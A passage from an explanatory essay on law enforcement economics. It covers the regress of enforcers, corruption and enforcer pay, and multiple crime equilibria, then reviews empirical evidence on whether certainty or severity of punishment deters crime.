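The argument's fourth premise is that society will impose the penalty. Stigler pointed out that the enforcer is always an agency, never "society", and that its staff need a reason to do the job well. He complained that agencies often look for large numbers of easy cases to improve their records. In the fiscal year 1966, the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, inspected 12,625 plants to check the labels on furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases. It spent $1,272,000 plus overheads, or about $6,000 a case before overheads, and had no way to judge whether it should have brought more cases or fewer.

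Better management might fix that. The argument's first premise, that people pursue their own interest, creates a deeper difficulty. If it is true of poachers, it is presumably true of wardens too.

### The regress of enforcement

Suppose a warden finds Carl with a deer. Arresting him would mean a struggle and a day in court, which the warden would pay £100 to avoid. If nobody will ever know, a selfish warden lets Carl go. He makes the arrest only if letting Carl go would cost him more than £100 on average, perhaps because an inspector checks on him. But the inspector would rather avoid the work too, so he also needs a threat, and so does whoever threatens him.

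The chain of enforcers can't go on forever, because there aren't enough people. Suppose it ends with a chief inspector whom nobody threatens. He has no reason to check on the inspector, so the inspector has no reason to check on the warden, and the warden lets Carl go. If Carl can work this out, he poaches, even though the fine is everything he owns.

The same difficulty can arise with a single enforcer. Suppose Bruno is deciding whether to keep £4,000 that belongs to Anna, who could recover it only by paying a lawyer £6,000. She may threaten to sue, and if Bruno believed her, he would pay. But once he had kept the money, suing would leave her £2,000 worse off. A threat is credible only if the person making it would have reason to carry it out when the time came. Bruno can see that Anna wouldn't, so he keeps the money. A harsher penalty, such as an additional £100,000 fine payable to the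 state, would make no difference, because Anna would still lose £2,000 by suing.

She could make the threat credible by paying the lawyer a non-refundable fee in advance. Suing would then cost her nothing more and bring in £4,000. A state does something similar when it hires police officers and judges before anyone has committed a crime. But a salary doesn't by itself give the warden a reason to arrest Carl, because the warden is paid the same if he doesn't.

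### Guarding the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. In Plato's *Republic*, however, Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz compared the two views in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), and concluded that an endless regress of guards is possible but not inevitable.

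Hurwicz observed that some penalties need no guard, such as devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. More importantly, some officials, whom he called intervenors, sympathise with the rules and refuse to behave corruptly. He thought such people were rare but did exist. One in the right place may be enough. If the chief inspector does his rounds because he thinks he ought to, the inspector has someone to fear and does his own job, so the warden has someone to fear too.

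Relying on intervenors saves the conclusion but weakens the argument, which was supposed to work even if everyone was selfish. A defender may accept this, because the aim was to restrain people without a conscience, and a society could do that by giving the powerful posts to people who have one. But it would have to identify those people first, and someone who wants bribes has an extra reason to apply for the posts.

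Hurwicz therefore looked for arrangements that work without intervenors. If supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove those who tolerate corruption. Ambition can also motivate officials to enforce the rules. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so they may well have acted from self-interest.

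Hurwicz also imagined a circle of guards, so that nobody goes unwatched. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. His claim that the circle works assumes that watching a guard makes him honest, which is the point at issue. Three guards who had split the treasure would have no reason to report one another. Relying on voters has a weakness too, because one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a selfish voter has little reason to spend an evening finding out which supervisor is corrupt.

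### Rule by expectation

Hume pointed toward a better answer in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), where he wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, so their governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". An emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinions. Hume added that a tyrant can do little with his own strength, so people fear him because they think others will obey him.

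Kavka's *Rule by Fear* (1983) explains how the belief that others will obey can sustain itself. Suppose everybody hates the ruler and nobody cares about justice. Each person still obeys because he expects the others to obey, including any order to punish him. A soldier who would rather not shoot a rebel fears that his comrades would shoot him for refusing, and each of those comrades fears the rest. The threats don't depend on an unthreatened person at the top, because the people who enforce them are also the people they threaten.

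The economist Kaushik Basu applies the same idea to ordinary law. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* (2021), he observes that drivers keep to the speed limit because they fear the traffic police, while the police stop speeding drivers because they fear their superiors. On Basu's view, a new statute changes what people expect of one another without making anyone stronger. If the new expectations are consistent with one another, each person does best by acting as the others expect. He calls the law a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to.

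A leader's power can have the same source. Basu imagines soldiers who face ten hills and will win a battle only if they all climb the same one, but have no time to discuss which. They follow the commander because each expects the rest to follow him. The commander doesn't need to be stronger than anyone else, as long as they all know who he is.

Expectations can end the regress even among selfish people, but they can also keep a society lawless. If the police expect their superiors not to care about speeding, and drivers know it, then ignoring the limit is best for everyone involved, even if the same statute is obeyed elsewhere. The legislator can set f, the severity of the penalty, but p, the probability of punishment, depends partly on whether officials act, which depends on what they expect of each other. Expectations can also change suddenly. Basu describes how Tunisian activists used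 social media to bring protesters onto the streets at the same time, so that nobody had to protest alone. President Ben Ali, whose police had intimidated his opponents for years, fled the country in January 2011.

### What an enforcer gains by enforcing

For such expectations to last, each enforcer must have more to lose by giving up than he would save. Suppose that punishing an offender now costs an enforcer c, and that if he does it he keeps a benefit worth v in every later period. The benefit may be his job, his neighbours' goodwill or the safety of his own property. Let δ be the fraction of its value that a benefit retains when it comes one period later. It is lower for impatient people, and for those who may not be there to enjoy the benefit. The future benefits are worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). He therefore punishes the offender if

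c ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

If an enforcer loses 10 now by doing his duty but gains 2 in every later period, he will do it when his discount factor δ is 0.9, because he values the future gains at 18. If his δ is 0.8, he values them at only 8 and won't. A rumour that the government will soon close his department could stop him by pushing his δ below the threshold of about 0.83.

Anna's threat may become credible in the same way. If suing Bruno would frighten other merchants into honesty and save her £300 a year, and her δ is 0.9, those savings are worth £2,700 to her. That is more than the £2,000 she would lose on the case, so she sues.

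The formula assumes that the enforcer bears the cost only once. If he also expects to meet a new offender in each later period with probability q, he keeps only v − qc per period on average. At a δ of 0.9, one offender every twenty periods reduces the value of his future from 18 to 13.5, which is still enough to make him act. One offender every ten periods reduces it to 9, and he gives up. The enforcer therefore loses little by maintaining a threat that usually works, but if people often defy it, carrying it out may not be worthwhile.

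Basu notes that this kind of cooperation breaks down when everyone knows when the last round will be, through the same backward reasoning that undid honest trade with a fixed number of deals. A warden who retires on Friday has no later wages to protect, so he may be willing to let Carl keep the deer on Thursday.

### Leaving punishment to others

When punishment benefits a whole group, each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as a gap in the common view that people cooperate because cheats are punished. First-order free riders are the cheats, who don't contribute to the common good. People who contribute but never punish cheats are second-order free riders, because they benefit from punishment that others carry out. The problem remains when the state punishes, because people must also decide whether to support the state's punishments.

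Henrich and Boyd report that even if punishing sometimes benefits the punisher, punishers can't become more than a modest share of the group. A shopkeeper might gain by chasing thieves off his street, but once two or three shopkeepers are doing it, the others can leave it to them.

The burden of punishing shrinks as punishment succeeds. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) showed in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* how this differs from the burden of cooperating. Someone who contributes to the common good is worse off than a defector by the amount he contributes, however few defectors there are. But a cooperator who punishes is worse off than one who doesn't only when there is somebody to punish. If punishing each defector takes a day's work, a villager who punishes them all loses ten days when there are ten defectors and none when there are none. So if a village already has little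 crime, weak pressure, such as mild disapproval of those who don't punish, is enough to keep people willing to do it.

Getting started is harder, because the first punisher in a village full of defectors faces all of them alone. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people first signal that they are willing to punish, and act only if enough others do the same. A would-be punisher who is alone loses little beyond the effort of signaling, and when there are enough punishers, they share the work.

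Another solution is to punish people who don't punish. One rule can cover every level of enforcement, which avoids a regress: do what the custom requires, and punish anyone who breaks this rule, including anyone who fails to punish. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that such a rule can be stable in large groups. The trouble is that it can sustain any custom, not only cooperation.

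Suppose a village forbids families to send their daughters to school, and boycotts both the families that disobey and those that keep trading with them. A family loses 3 a year in missed opportunities if it obeys, 1 if it joins a boycott, and 20 if it is boycotted. Sending a daughter to school would save a family 3 but lose it 20, and refusing to join a boycott would save it 1 but also lose it 20. Every family therefore obeys, even if each one privately thinks the rule is stupid and would be better off without it. Since no boycott is ever needed, families lose almost nothing by enforcing the custom.

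The calculation is the same whatever the custom requires, so punishment could protect a rule against theft or a rule that required people to steal from outsiders. Boyd and Richerson's result helps the argument's defenders by showing that selfish people could maintain penalties for wrongdoing, but it gives no reason to expect them to penalise wrongdoing rather than something else.

### Bribes and wages

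Enforcers may also profit from not enforcing. *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) explains that bribery weakens deterrence because a bribe costs the offender less than the penalty he avoids. Suppose wardens catch one poacher in ten, and the fine is £20,000. Carl values a day's hunting at £500, so the expected fine of £2,000 keeps him at home. If he can bribe the warden with £4,000 instead, his expected cost falls to £400, and he goes hunting. The reserve can't correct this by raising the fine, because £20,000 is all Carl has.

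Punishing bribery can help even if it doesn't stop the bribes. If a court has a one in ten chance of discovering the bribe and taking Carl's remaining £16,000, being caught costs him £5,600 on average instead of £4,000. His expected cost per hunt rises to £560, and he stays at home again, as long as the warden doesn't lower his price.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers enough to make them afraid of losing their jobs. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* at MIT sets out the decision. An official earns a wage w and could earn u elsewhere. If he takes a bribe b, he loses his job with probability q and otherwise keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty is at least as good for him when

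w − u ≥ b(1 − q)/q.

To deter a warden from taking a £4,000 bribe when he has a one in five chance of being dismissed for it, his wage must be £16,000 higher than he could earn elsewhere. If the chance of dismissal is one in two, a premium of £4,000 is enough. These figures are for a job that lasts one period. A warden with a long career ahead of him would lose the premium every year if dismissed, so a much smaller premium is enough. A warden about to retire has little future pay to lose, so Becker and Stigler suggested a pension that officers would lose if dismissed.

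Severe penalties can raise the premium needed to keep wardens honest, because poachers will offer larger bribes to avoid them. A richer poacher who faces a fine of £40,000 might offer £8,000, and the premium would then have to be £32,000 at the same risk of dismissal. High pay doesn't end the regress either, because somebody still has to catch corrupt wardens. As the chance of catching them, q, approaches zero, the necessary premium grows without limit, just as the necessary fine does when the police catch hardly anyone.

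Becker and Stigler also proposed letting enforcers share in the money that offenders pay. A warden who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe, but he does have a reason to plant a dead deer in an innocent man's van. Polinsky and Shavell found that rewards for reporting offences can reduce or eliminate bribery, but that they also encourage framing. Framing raises e, the chance that a law-abiding person suffers the penalty, and so reduces the deterrent, (p − e)f.

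Enforcers whose income comes from fines depend on people continuing to offend. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic analysis of enforcers who are paid for each detection, points out that strong deterrence reduces their revenue. Because enforcers can foresee this, it may be impossible to induce them to monitor people intensively. If the warden is paid for catching poachers, he earns more by catching some each month than by patrolling so well that they all give up.

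Rewards open to the general public may also lead too many people to hunt the same offenders, a problem Polinsky and Shavell compare to overfishing. They add that catching offenders often takes force, which states are usually unwilling to let private people use. That leaves most of the work to salaried officials, whose pay doesn't depend on how many people they catch.

### When many people offend at once

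Even honest and hard-working enforcers can handle only so many cases. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, an offence is worth £100 to anyone who commits it, the fine is £1,000, and the police can deal with 50 offenders a week. If 20 people offend in a week, the police catch them all, and each loses £900 on balance. If everyone offends, each has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so the expected fine is £50 and each offender gains £50 on average.

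| Offenders in a week | Detection probability | Expected fine | Does the offence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | £1,000 | No |
| 250 | 20% | £200 | No |
| 500 | 10% | £100 | Break-even |
| 1,000 | 5% | £50 | Yes |

The town can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one in which nobody offends and one in which everybody does. The law, the police and the people's characters are the same in both. Whether the deterrence condition holds depends on how many other people are offending, because that number affects p.

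To get the town out of the high-crime state with a heavier fine, the legislature would have to raise the fine above £2,000. It could instead borrow enough officers from elsewhere to handle more than 100 cases a week. Once offending stopped, it could send them home, and the original fine and police force would keep the peace. This result is more hopeful than most in the theory of enforcement because a temporary effort can have a permanent effect.

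The town may not need the extra officers. The police could publish a list of all the residents and announce that they will always deal first with the offenders nearest the top. The first 50 people are certain to be caught if they offend, so they stop. The next 50 can see that nobody above them will use up the officers' time, so they stop too, and so on down to the thousandth. Nobody then has a reason to offend, even though the police can still handle only 50 cases.

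*Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment* (Johnson, 2015) tested this idea in computer simulations of 200 players, each more tempted to defect than the one before. Cooperators divided a limited capacity to punish among the defectors. Cooperation lasted under almost all the conditions tested when everyone started by cooperating. When everyone started by defecting, getting them to cooperate took much stronger punishment, because the punishers spread their efforts over too many people.

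Johnson then made each defector liable to punishment only if the player just ahead of her was cooperating. When one player started cooperating, the next became liable, so cooperation spread down the line. In about 12 per cent of the conditions, this "single file" method couldn't start cooperation, even though players would have kept cooperating once they had begun. When Johnson applied the same rule to groups of ten, making each group liable once 80 per cent of the group ahead cooperated, that figure fell to about 3 per cent. Both methods still worked fairly well when Johnson put a quarter of the players in the wrong places.

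His order runs from the most cooperative player to the least. If the town's list instead began with 50 people whom no penalty could deter, they would occupy the police every week, and everyone below them could offend without being punished. The police should put such people last, so that officers are free to deal with them because everyone higher on the list has been deterred. To do this, the police must know who these people are, which is harder in a town than in a simulation.

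A tyrant can use the same device. In Basu's "Incarceration Game", ten million citizens want to overthrow a ruler whose jail holds only ten people. Each citizen values joining the protest at 100 and would lose 200 by going to jail, so he protests if his chance of jail is below one half. By threatening to jail ten people from a list of twenty, the ruler can keep those twenty at home, but the other 9,999,980 will still protest. He instead announces that he will jail the ten oldest protesters. The ten oldest citizens therefore stay at home, which would make the next ten the oldest protesters, so they stay at home too, and the same reasoning continues until nobody protests.

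The scheme depends on people knowing the order and trusting each other to reason from it. Basu thinks a rougher order would work well enough for a ruler, such as opposition leaders first, then journalists, then some other group. He acknowledges that people like Gandhi and Mandela don't respond to such threats, and a few of them could undo the scheme. If ten citizens protest whatever happens, they fill the jail, and everyone younger than all ten can join them safely.

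### When people disagree about what is wrong

So far we have assumed that enforcers can recognise an offence. John Locke doubted that people without a government could do this reliably. In his *Second Treatise* (1689), he held that everyone in a state of nature has the right to punish those who violate the rights of others. But according to an introduction to his thought by Essential Scholars (2022), he worried that people who judge their own cases will favour themselves and their friends, and that anger and revenge will "carry them too far" in punishing others. People who expect biased or excessive punishment may attack first.

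Besides self-love, moral disagreement is a danger. Barrett (2019), in *Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature*, examined Hobbes's and Locke's accounts using game theory and experiments on punishment. He concluded that people need government less to restrain the wicked or the relentlessly selfish than to keep the peace among those who disagree about morality. If Bruno sincerely believes that the £4,000 was his fee for selling the timber, he will see Anna's boycott as an attack on an honest man. His friends may agree and boycott her in return. Both sides are then punishing what they see as wrongdoing, and provoking further punishment.

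Disagreement can also remove the deterrent altogether. Suppose half a village shuns anyone who testifies against a neighbour, and the other half shuns anyone who refuses to. A witness faces equal shunning whether or not he testifies, so p equals e and (p − e)f is zero. More severe shunning would make him more miserable without giving him a reason to prefer either choice.

A government can help here, even if its judgement is no better than the villagers', by choosing one rule and announcing it. People then know which acts will bring a penalty and can tell a penalty from an attack. But the government's officers, jurors and taxpayers come from the same divided public. Stigler suggested that an enforcement agency's small budget may show that the public doesn't want the law enforced, since a legislature can cut an agency's funds more easily than it can repeal a statute, and juries can refuse to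 convict. Hurwicz suggested that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, may have been a law that no arrangement of guardians could have made effective in the society that passed it.

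## Do offences fall when detection or penalties rise?

If offenders weigh the possible punishment against the gain, offences should fall when either the chance of punishment, p, or its severity, f, rises. Economists express this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in offences when p or f rises by 1 per cent. If a 10 per cent longer sentence cuts burglaries by 2 per cent, the elasticity of burglary with respect to sentence length is −0.2.

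### Why crime figures are hard to interpret

If a state doubles its sentence for burglary from one year to two and burglaries fall, the longer sentence may have deterred burglars. But burglaries would fall even if it deterred nobody, because a man who would have broken into ten houses in the year after his release is still in prison. Criminologists call this second effect incapacitation. It prevents burglaries without giving anyone a reason not to burgle. Time in prison may also change how people behave after release. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the field evidence, reports his and two colleagues' conclusion that prison either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it, compared with punishments served outside prison.

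Crime also affects punishment. A city with a lot of crime may hire more police, so a simple comparison of cities can make it look as if police cause crime. A wave of burglaries overstretches the police and lowers the chance of catching each burglar, which can make it look as if the lower chance of being caught caused the burglaries.

Differences in how police record crime can also create a false link between more certain imprisonment and less crime. Suppose two towns each have 100 burglaries and send ten burglars to prison, but the police in the second town record only 50 of the burglaries. The second town's records show half as much burglary and twice the chance of imprisonment, 20 per cent instead of 10, as if certainty deterred burglars, even though the true figures are the same in both towns. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, explain that this problem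 and the effect of crime on punishment undermined the studies of the 1960s and 1970s, which consistently found less crime where imprisonment was more certain.

In the 1990s researchers estimated how crime responds to the number of people in prison. The elasticities they found ranged from zero to −0.4, but these mix deterrence with incapacitation. Durlauf and Nagin add that the number of prisoners is a result of the probability and severity of punishment rather than a measure of either. A country may have few prisoners because its threats deter almost everyone, or because its police catch few offenders.

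Governments also tend to pass reforms together. Astral Codex Ten's *Do longer prison sentences reduce crime?* points out that if a state lengthens sentences and hires more police at the same time, researchers may credit the longer sentences with a fall in crime that the extra police caused. The better studies therefore use randomised trials or natural experiments, in which some event changes p or f for one group but not for a similar group.

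### Police on the street

In September 1944 the German army occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud changed much less. Nagin finds this kind of evidence the most convincing, because the number of police changed for a reason unrelated to crime. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied a similar change in Washington, D.C., during the terrorism alerts that followed the attacks of September 2001. Crime around the National Mall fell when the alert level rose to "high", which happened four times between March 2002 and July 2003. The city reportedly had about 50% more police on duty there during each of these alerts.

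Where officers stand matters as well as how many there are. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and street corners produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd chose some of these "hot spots" at random and roughly doubled the patrols there. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions. Offenders didn't seem to move to neighbouring streets, and in some places crime fell there too.

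Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as sentinels, by being where someone would otherwise offend, rather than by catching people afterwards. Researchers found no sign that answering calls faster leads to more arrests, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left. An officer on the corner raises p almost to 1 for a robbery there but doesn't change p for a forged invoice, which fits what happened in Denmark. This also makes arrest figures a poor guide to p, because they leave out the opportunities that people judged too risky, as when a robber sees the officer and walks on.

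### Denmark's DNA database

The patrol studies don't show how much p rose, so they can't provide an elasticity for detection itself. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), Anker, Doleac and Landersø give what they believe is the first such estimate. In May 2005 Denmark extended its DNA database from suspects in a few very serious crimes to anyone charged with an offence that could bring 18 months in prison. The share of charged men whom the police added to the database rose from 4 per cent in May to almost 40 per cent in October.

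The researchers studied 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 whom police charged in the two years before or after the change. They left out the summer of 2005, when police were still putting the new rules into practice, and allowed for existing trends. Men charged in the autumn were much like men charged in the spring, but were far more likely to be in the database. Registration cut the probability of a conviction for a new offence within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent.

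That figure counts only crimes that the police solved, and the database helped them solve more. Anker and colleagues used the laboratory's delays to separate deterrence from better detection. A DNA sample could take four weeks to process, so a database match can't have led the police to someone they charged within three weeks of the crime. A fall in these quick cases reflects deterrence alone, while the change in slower cases reflects both effects.

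Over three years, registration reduced new crimes by an estimated 0.52 per man, or 32 per cent, from a starting level of 1.63. It raised the chance that the police would solve a given crime from about 40 per cent to just under 45, an increase of roughly 12 per cent. Dividing the 32 per cent fall by the 12 per cent rise gives an elasticity of crime with respect to detection of about −2.7.

This is a very strong response, but the estimate is sensitive to the size of the increase in detection, which was small. If p had really risen by 16 per cent, the elasticity would be −2. The men also knew that the police had just taken their DNA, and may have thought this made capture nearly certain. If so, they were responding to a much bigger rise in p than the real one, as Anker and colleagues acknowledge. All the men had already been charged with a crime, and the researchers warn against extending the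 result to everyone else. They found no significant deterrence among the older offenders in their sample.

Doleac's earlier study of DNA databases in seven American states found smaller effects. According to Undark's *Do DNA Databases Make Would-Be Criminals Think Twice?*, violent offenders who gave a sample were 17 per cent less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders were 6 per cent less likely.

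The estimated effects of increasing police numbers are smaller still. Anker and colleagues cite work by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary in which 10 per cent more police meant 6.7 per cent fewer murders, 5.6 per cent fewer robberies and 2.3 per cent fewer burglaries. The two sets of figures are compatible, because hiring 10 per cent more officers probably raises p by less than 10 per cent.

### Longer sentences

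The strongest evidence that longer sentences deter comes from Italy. On 1 August 2006 the government released about 22,000 people, over a third of all prisoners, by suspending the last three years of most sentences. Anyone who, within five years, committed another crime serious enough for a sentence of at least two years would have to serve the suspended time on top of the new sentence.

A man pardoned three years into a five-year sentence faced two extra years in prison if he reoffended, while a man pardoned after four years of the same sentence faced only one. The difference depended on when each had gone to prison. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that each additional month of suspended sentence cut the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, an elasticity of −0.74.

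Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, noticed another possible explanation. The man facing the longer threat had also spent a year less in Italy's overcrowded prisons. If prison makes people more likely to offend, he would have offended less even without the threat. Roodman still thinks deterrence is the more likely cause. The prisons refilled within a couple of years, yet crime settled below its level before the pardon. The people released therefore seem to have been less criminal than those who replaced them in prison, even though they had probably spent longer there.

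The pardon also showed the effect of incapacitation. The threat of punishment restrained some of the released prisoners, but it was much less effective than imprisonment. Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael estimated that the pardon led to about 18 additional crimes a year for each person released, mostly thefts and robberies.

California made a far harsher threat in 1994. Under its "three strikes" law, someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for two such crimes but convicted of a lesser offence in one case. Police rearrested the first group about 15 per cent less often after release. Roodman converts this into an elasticity of −0.12.

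Roodman reanalysed the data and began to doubt even this. The people with two strikes had fewer arrests to begin with, 7.57 on average against 8.53, so they may simply have been less active offenders. Almost all the difference in later arrests was in drug offences. Roodman could not see why a possible life sentence would deter drug dealing but not the thefts and burglaries that sometimes pay for drugs. He concluded that the law provides no compelling evidence of deterrence.

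Either way, many people kept offending. For someone with two strikes, a £200 theft with a 5 per cent chance of a 25-year sentence leads to an average of fifteen months in prison. Few people would give up fifteen months of freedom for £200. If those who kept stealing valued freedom as much as most people do, the law had made their thefts irrational without preventing them.

At 18, young Americans in most states move from juvenile courts to adult ones, which punish more severely. If they respond to severity, offending should drop suddenly at 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed the arrests of about 64,000 young people in Florida week by week and found no significant drop. They did find that adult courts reduced reoffending through incapacitation, by keeping more of those arrested locked up. About 18 per cent of those arrested just before they turned 18 were arrested again within 30 days,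 against about 8 per cent of those arrested just after.

Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey to test whether young men noticed the change. When the law began treating them as adults, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. But the increase was modest, and teenagers may give less weight to the future than older people do. These studies are better evidence about teenagers than about deterrence in general.

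Laws that add years to a sentence for using a gun also help researchers separate deterrence from incapacitation. A robber who would have served three years anyway is in prison for the first year whether or not the law extends his sentence to six, so if gun robberies fall in the first year after the law takes effect, deterrence must be the reason. David Abrams found such a fall, with an elasticity of about −0.1, but no clear change in gun assaults. When Roodman used monthly figures and filled gaps in the data to cover twice as much of the population, he could no longer distinguish the fall in robberies from a decline that had already begun. In Richmond, Virginia, Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect from a programme that sent felons who used guns to the federal courts, where they faced much longer sentences.

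Ashna Arora's study of American prosecutors looked at deterrence and incapacitation together. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do longer sentences reduce crime?* (2019), Republican prosecutors obtain longer sentences than Democratic and independent ones, but crime in their counties is no lower. This is a surprisingly poor result for severity, because longer sentences should reduce crime by keeping offenders in prison, even if they deter no one. However, county crime rates may be too crude to show small effects.

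Weak responses to very long sentences fit Polinsky and Shavell's point that later years in prison may matter less to an offender than the first. If he counts each year as 10 per cent less bad than the one before, raising his sentence from one year to two makes it 90 per cent worse in his eyes, while raising it from 20 years to 25 makes it only about 6 per cent worse.

### The first months of prison

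Short jail sentences have worked better. In New Jersey, David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski ran a randomised trial with 198 people on probation who had fallen behind on fines and other court-ordered payments. One group received only a notice that they had violated their probation and could go to jail. In this group, 39 per cent paid everything they owed, compared with 13 per cent of those who received no notice. A third group received the notice along with community service and help finding work, and did no better than the first.

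The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". The threat of a short stay in jail was enough, but the probationers had reason to think it would be carried out if they didn't pay. The trial dealt with unpaid debts rather than new crimes, and the authorities already knew each debtor's name, so p was far higher than it is for most burglaries.

The sharp thresholds in drink-driving laws also create a natural experiment. In *Punishment and Deterrence* (2014), Benjamin Hansen compared drivers in Washington State whose breath tests put them just above or just below a legal limit. Drivers just over the ordinary limit of 0.08 per cent were about 17 per cent less likely to drive drunk again than those just under it, who escaped the punishment. Crossing the limit for an aggravated offence, 0.15 per cent, brought a heavier punishment and a further reduction of about 9 per cent. The comparison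 is a good one because a driver's exact reading near a limit is largely luck. However, it measures the whole effect of being punished, which includes treatment and licence suspension as well as fear of the next penalty.

Two publications from 2026 also contain evidence for severity. The American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026) summarises research on fraud in Finland, where 11 per cent of people charged with financial crimes go to prison, compared with 36 per cent of those charged with property crimes. Kristiina Huttunen and colleagues found that prison made fraud defendants less likely to reoffend, and that misconduct by the defendants' colleagues also fell. Those colleagues had seen someone they knew go to prison for fraud but were still free themselves, so incapacitation can't explain why they behaved better.

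In *Sentencing severity, victim behaviour, and the prevention of domestic violence*, Costa, Masi and colleagues (2026) studied a 2015 Brazilian law that raised the penalties for killing women because of their sex. Using ten years of records from the state of Rio Grande do Sul, they compared women from places where more men had a history of violence against women with women from places where fewer did. Domestic violence fell after the reform, especially injuries, threats and fighting. Neither incapacitation nor a change in reporting appeared to explain the fall. Women also asked the courts for protection more often and earlier in the abuse.

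The Brazilian result makes the effects of certainty and severity harder to separate. If more women went to the authorities because the law now treated violence as a serious offence, the harsher penalty also raised p. Severity can lower p when it makes juries reluctant to convict, but here it seems to have raised it. Because p seems to have risen along with the penalty, the study can't show how much men would have responded to the heavier penalty alone.

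### Swift and certain punishment

Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, tried to make punishment certain and prompt, as Beccaria had wanted. Alm was receiving reports on probationers who had failed or missed as many as ten drug tests before anyone told the court. He created a programme called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), in which probationers telephoned each morning to learn whether they had a test that day. Those who failed faced a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and a short stay in jail.

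Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE by randomly assigning 493 probationers to the programme or to ordinary probation and comparing the two groups after a year.

| Outcome after 12 months | Ordinary probation | HOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Failed drug tests | 46% | 13% |
| Missed appointments | 23% | 9% |
| Arrested for a new crime | 47% | 21% |
| Average days in jail or prison | 267 | 138 |

HOPE readily jailed people for small violations, yet its probationers spent about half as long behind bars as the comparison group, as one would expect if the threat was working. After more than six years, the difference in new arrests had shrunk, with 42 per cent of HOPE probationers rearrested against 47 per cent of the comparison group, though by then over a third of the comparison group had also joined HOPE.

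The United States government then paid for a larger trial to see whether HOPE would work elsewhere. It began in 2012 in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, according to CrimeSolutions, a government guide to crime programmes. About 1,500 people took part. Over 650 days, the police arrested 40 per cent of the HOPE group and 44 per cent of those on ordinary probation, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The courts convicted 28 per cent of the HOPE group of a new crime and 26 per cent of the others. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) concluded that HOPE was unlikely to bring better results at lower cost for most moderate- and high-risk probationers. A similar trial in Delaware also found little difference in new arrests.

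The four counties met most violations with a hearing and a penalty, though usually within a week rather than three days. Kleiman complained that the trial had imposed a rigid design without adapting it to local conditions, whereas Alm thought the counties had departed too far from his model. Alm also said that HOPE had never relied on punishment alone but had included support and treatment. If he is right, the Hawaiian results are weaker evidence for deterrence than they first appeared.

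Frequent drug tests raise the chance of detecting drug use, but not the chance that police will catch a burglar. HOPE can therefore reduce burglary only indirectly, for instance by keeping people off the drugs that they steal to buy. The later trials are evidence against the idea that quick punishment for small violations will turn people away from crime in general. They provide much less evidence about what would happen if punishment for burglary itself became quick and certain.

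### What the reviews conclude

The elasticities from these studies differ widely.

| What changed | Who estimated it | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, Denmark | Anker and colleagues | −2.7 |
| Number of police, American cities | Chalfin and McCrary | −0.67 (murder), −0.56 (robbery), −0.23 (burglary) |
| Suspended sentence, Italy | Drago, Galbiati and Vertova | −0.74 |
| Three strikes, California | Helland and Tabarrok, as converted by Roodman | −0.12 |
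| Extra years for using a gun, United States | Abrams | −0.1 |

The results in the table come from different people, crimes and countries, so they are not directly comparable, but their general pattern agrees with the main reviews. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of attractive lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime, rather than the severity of the punishment.

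He chose the word "apprehension" carefully, because nearly all the evidence is about the chance that the police catch the offender. Punishment also depends on whether prosecutors charge him, a court convicts him and the judge imposes a penalty. The evidence therefore gives no support to laws that make prison compulsory after conviction, although these also make punishment more certain.

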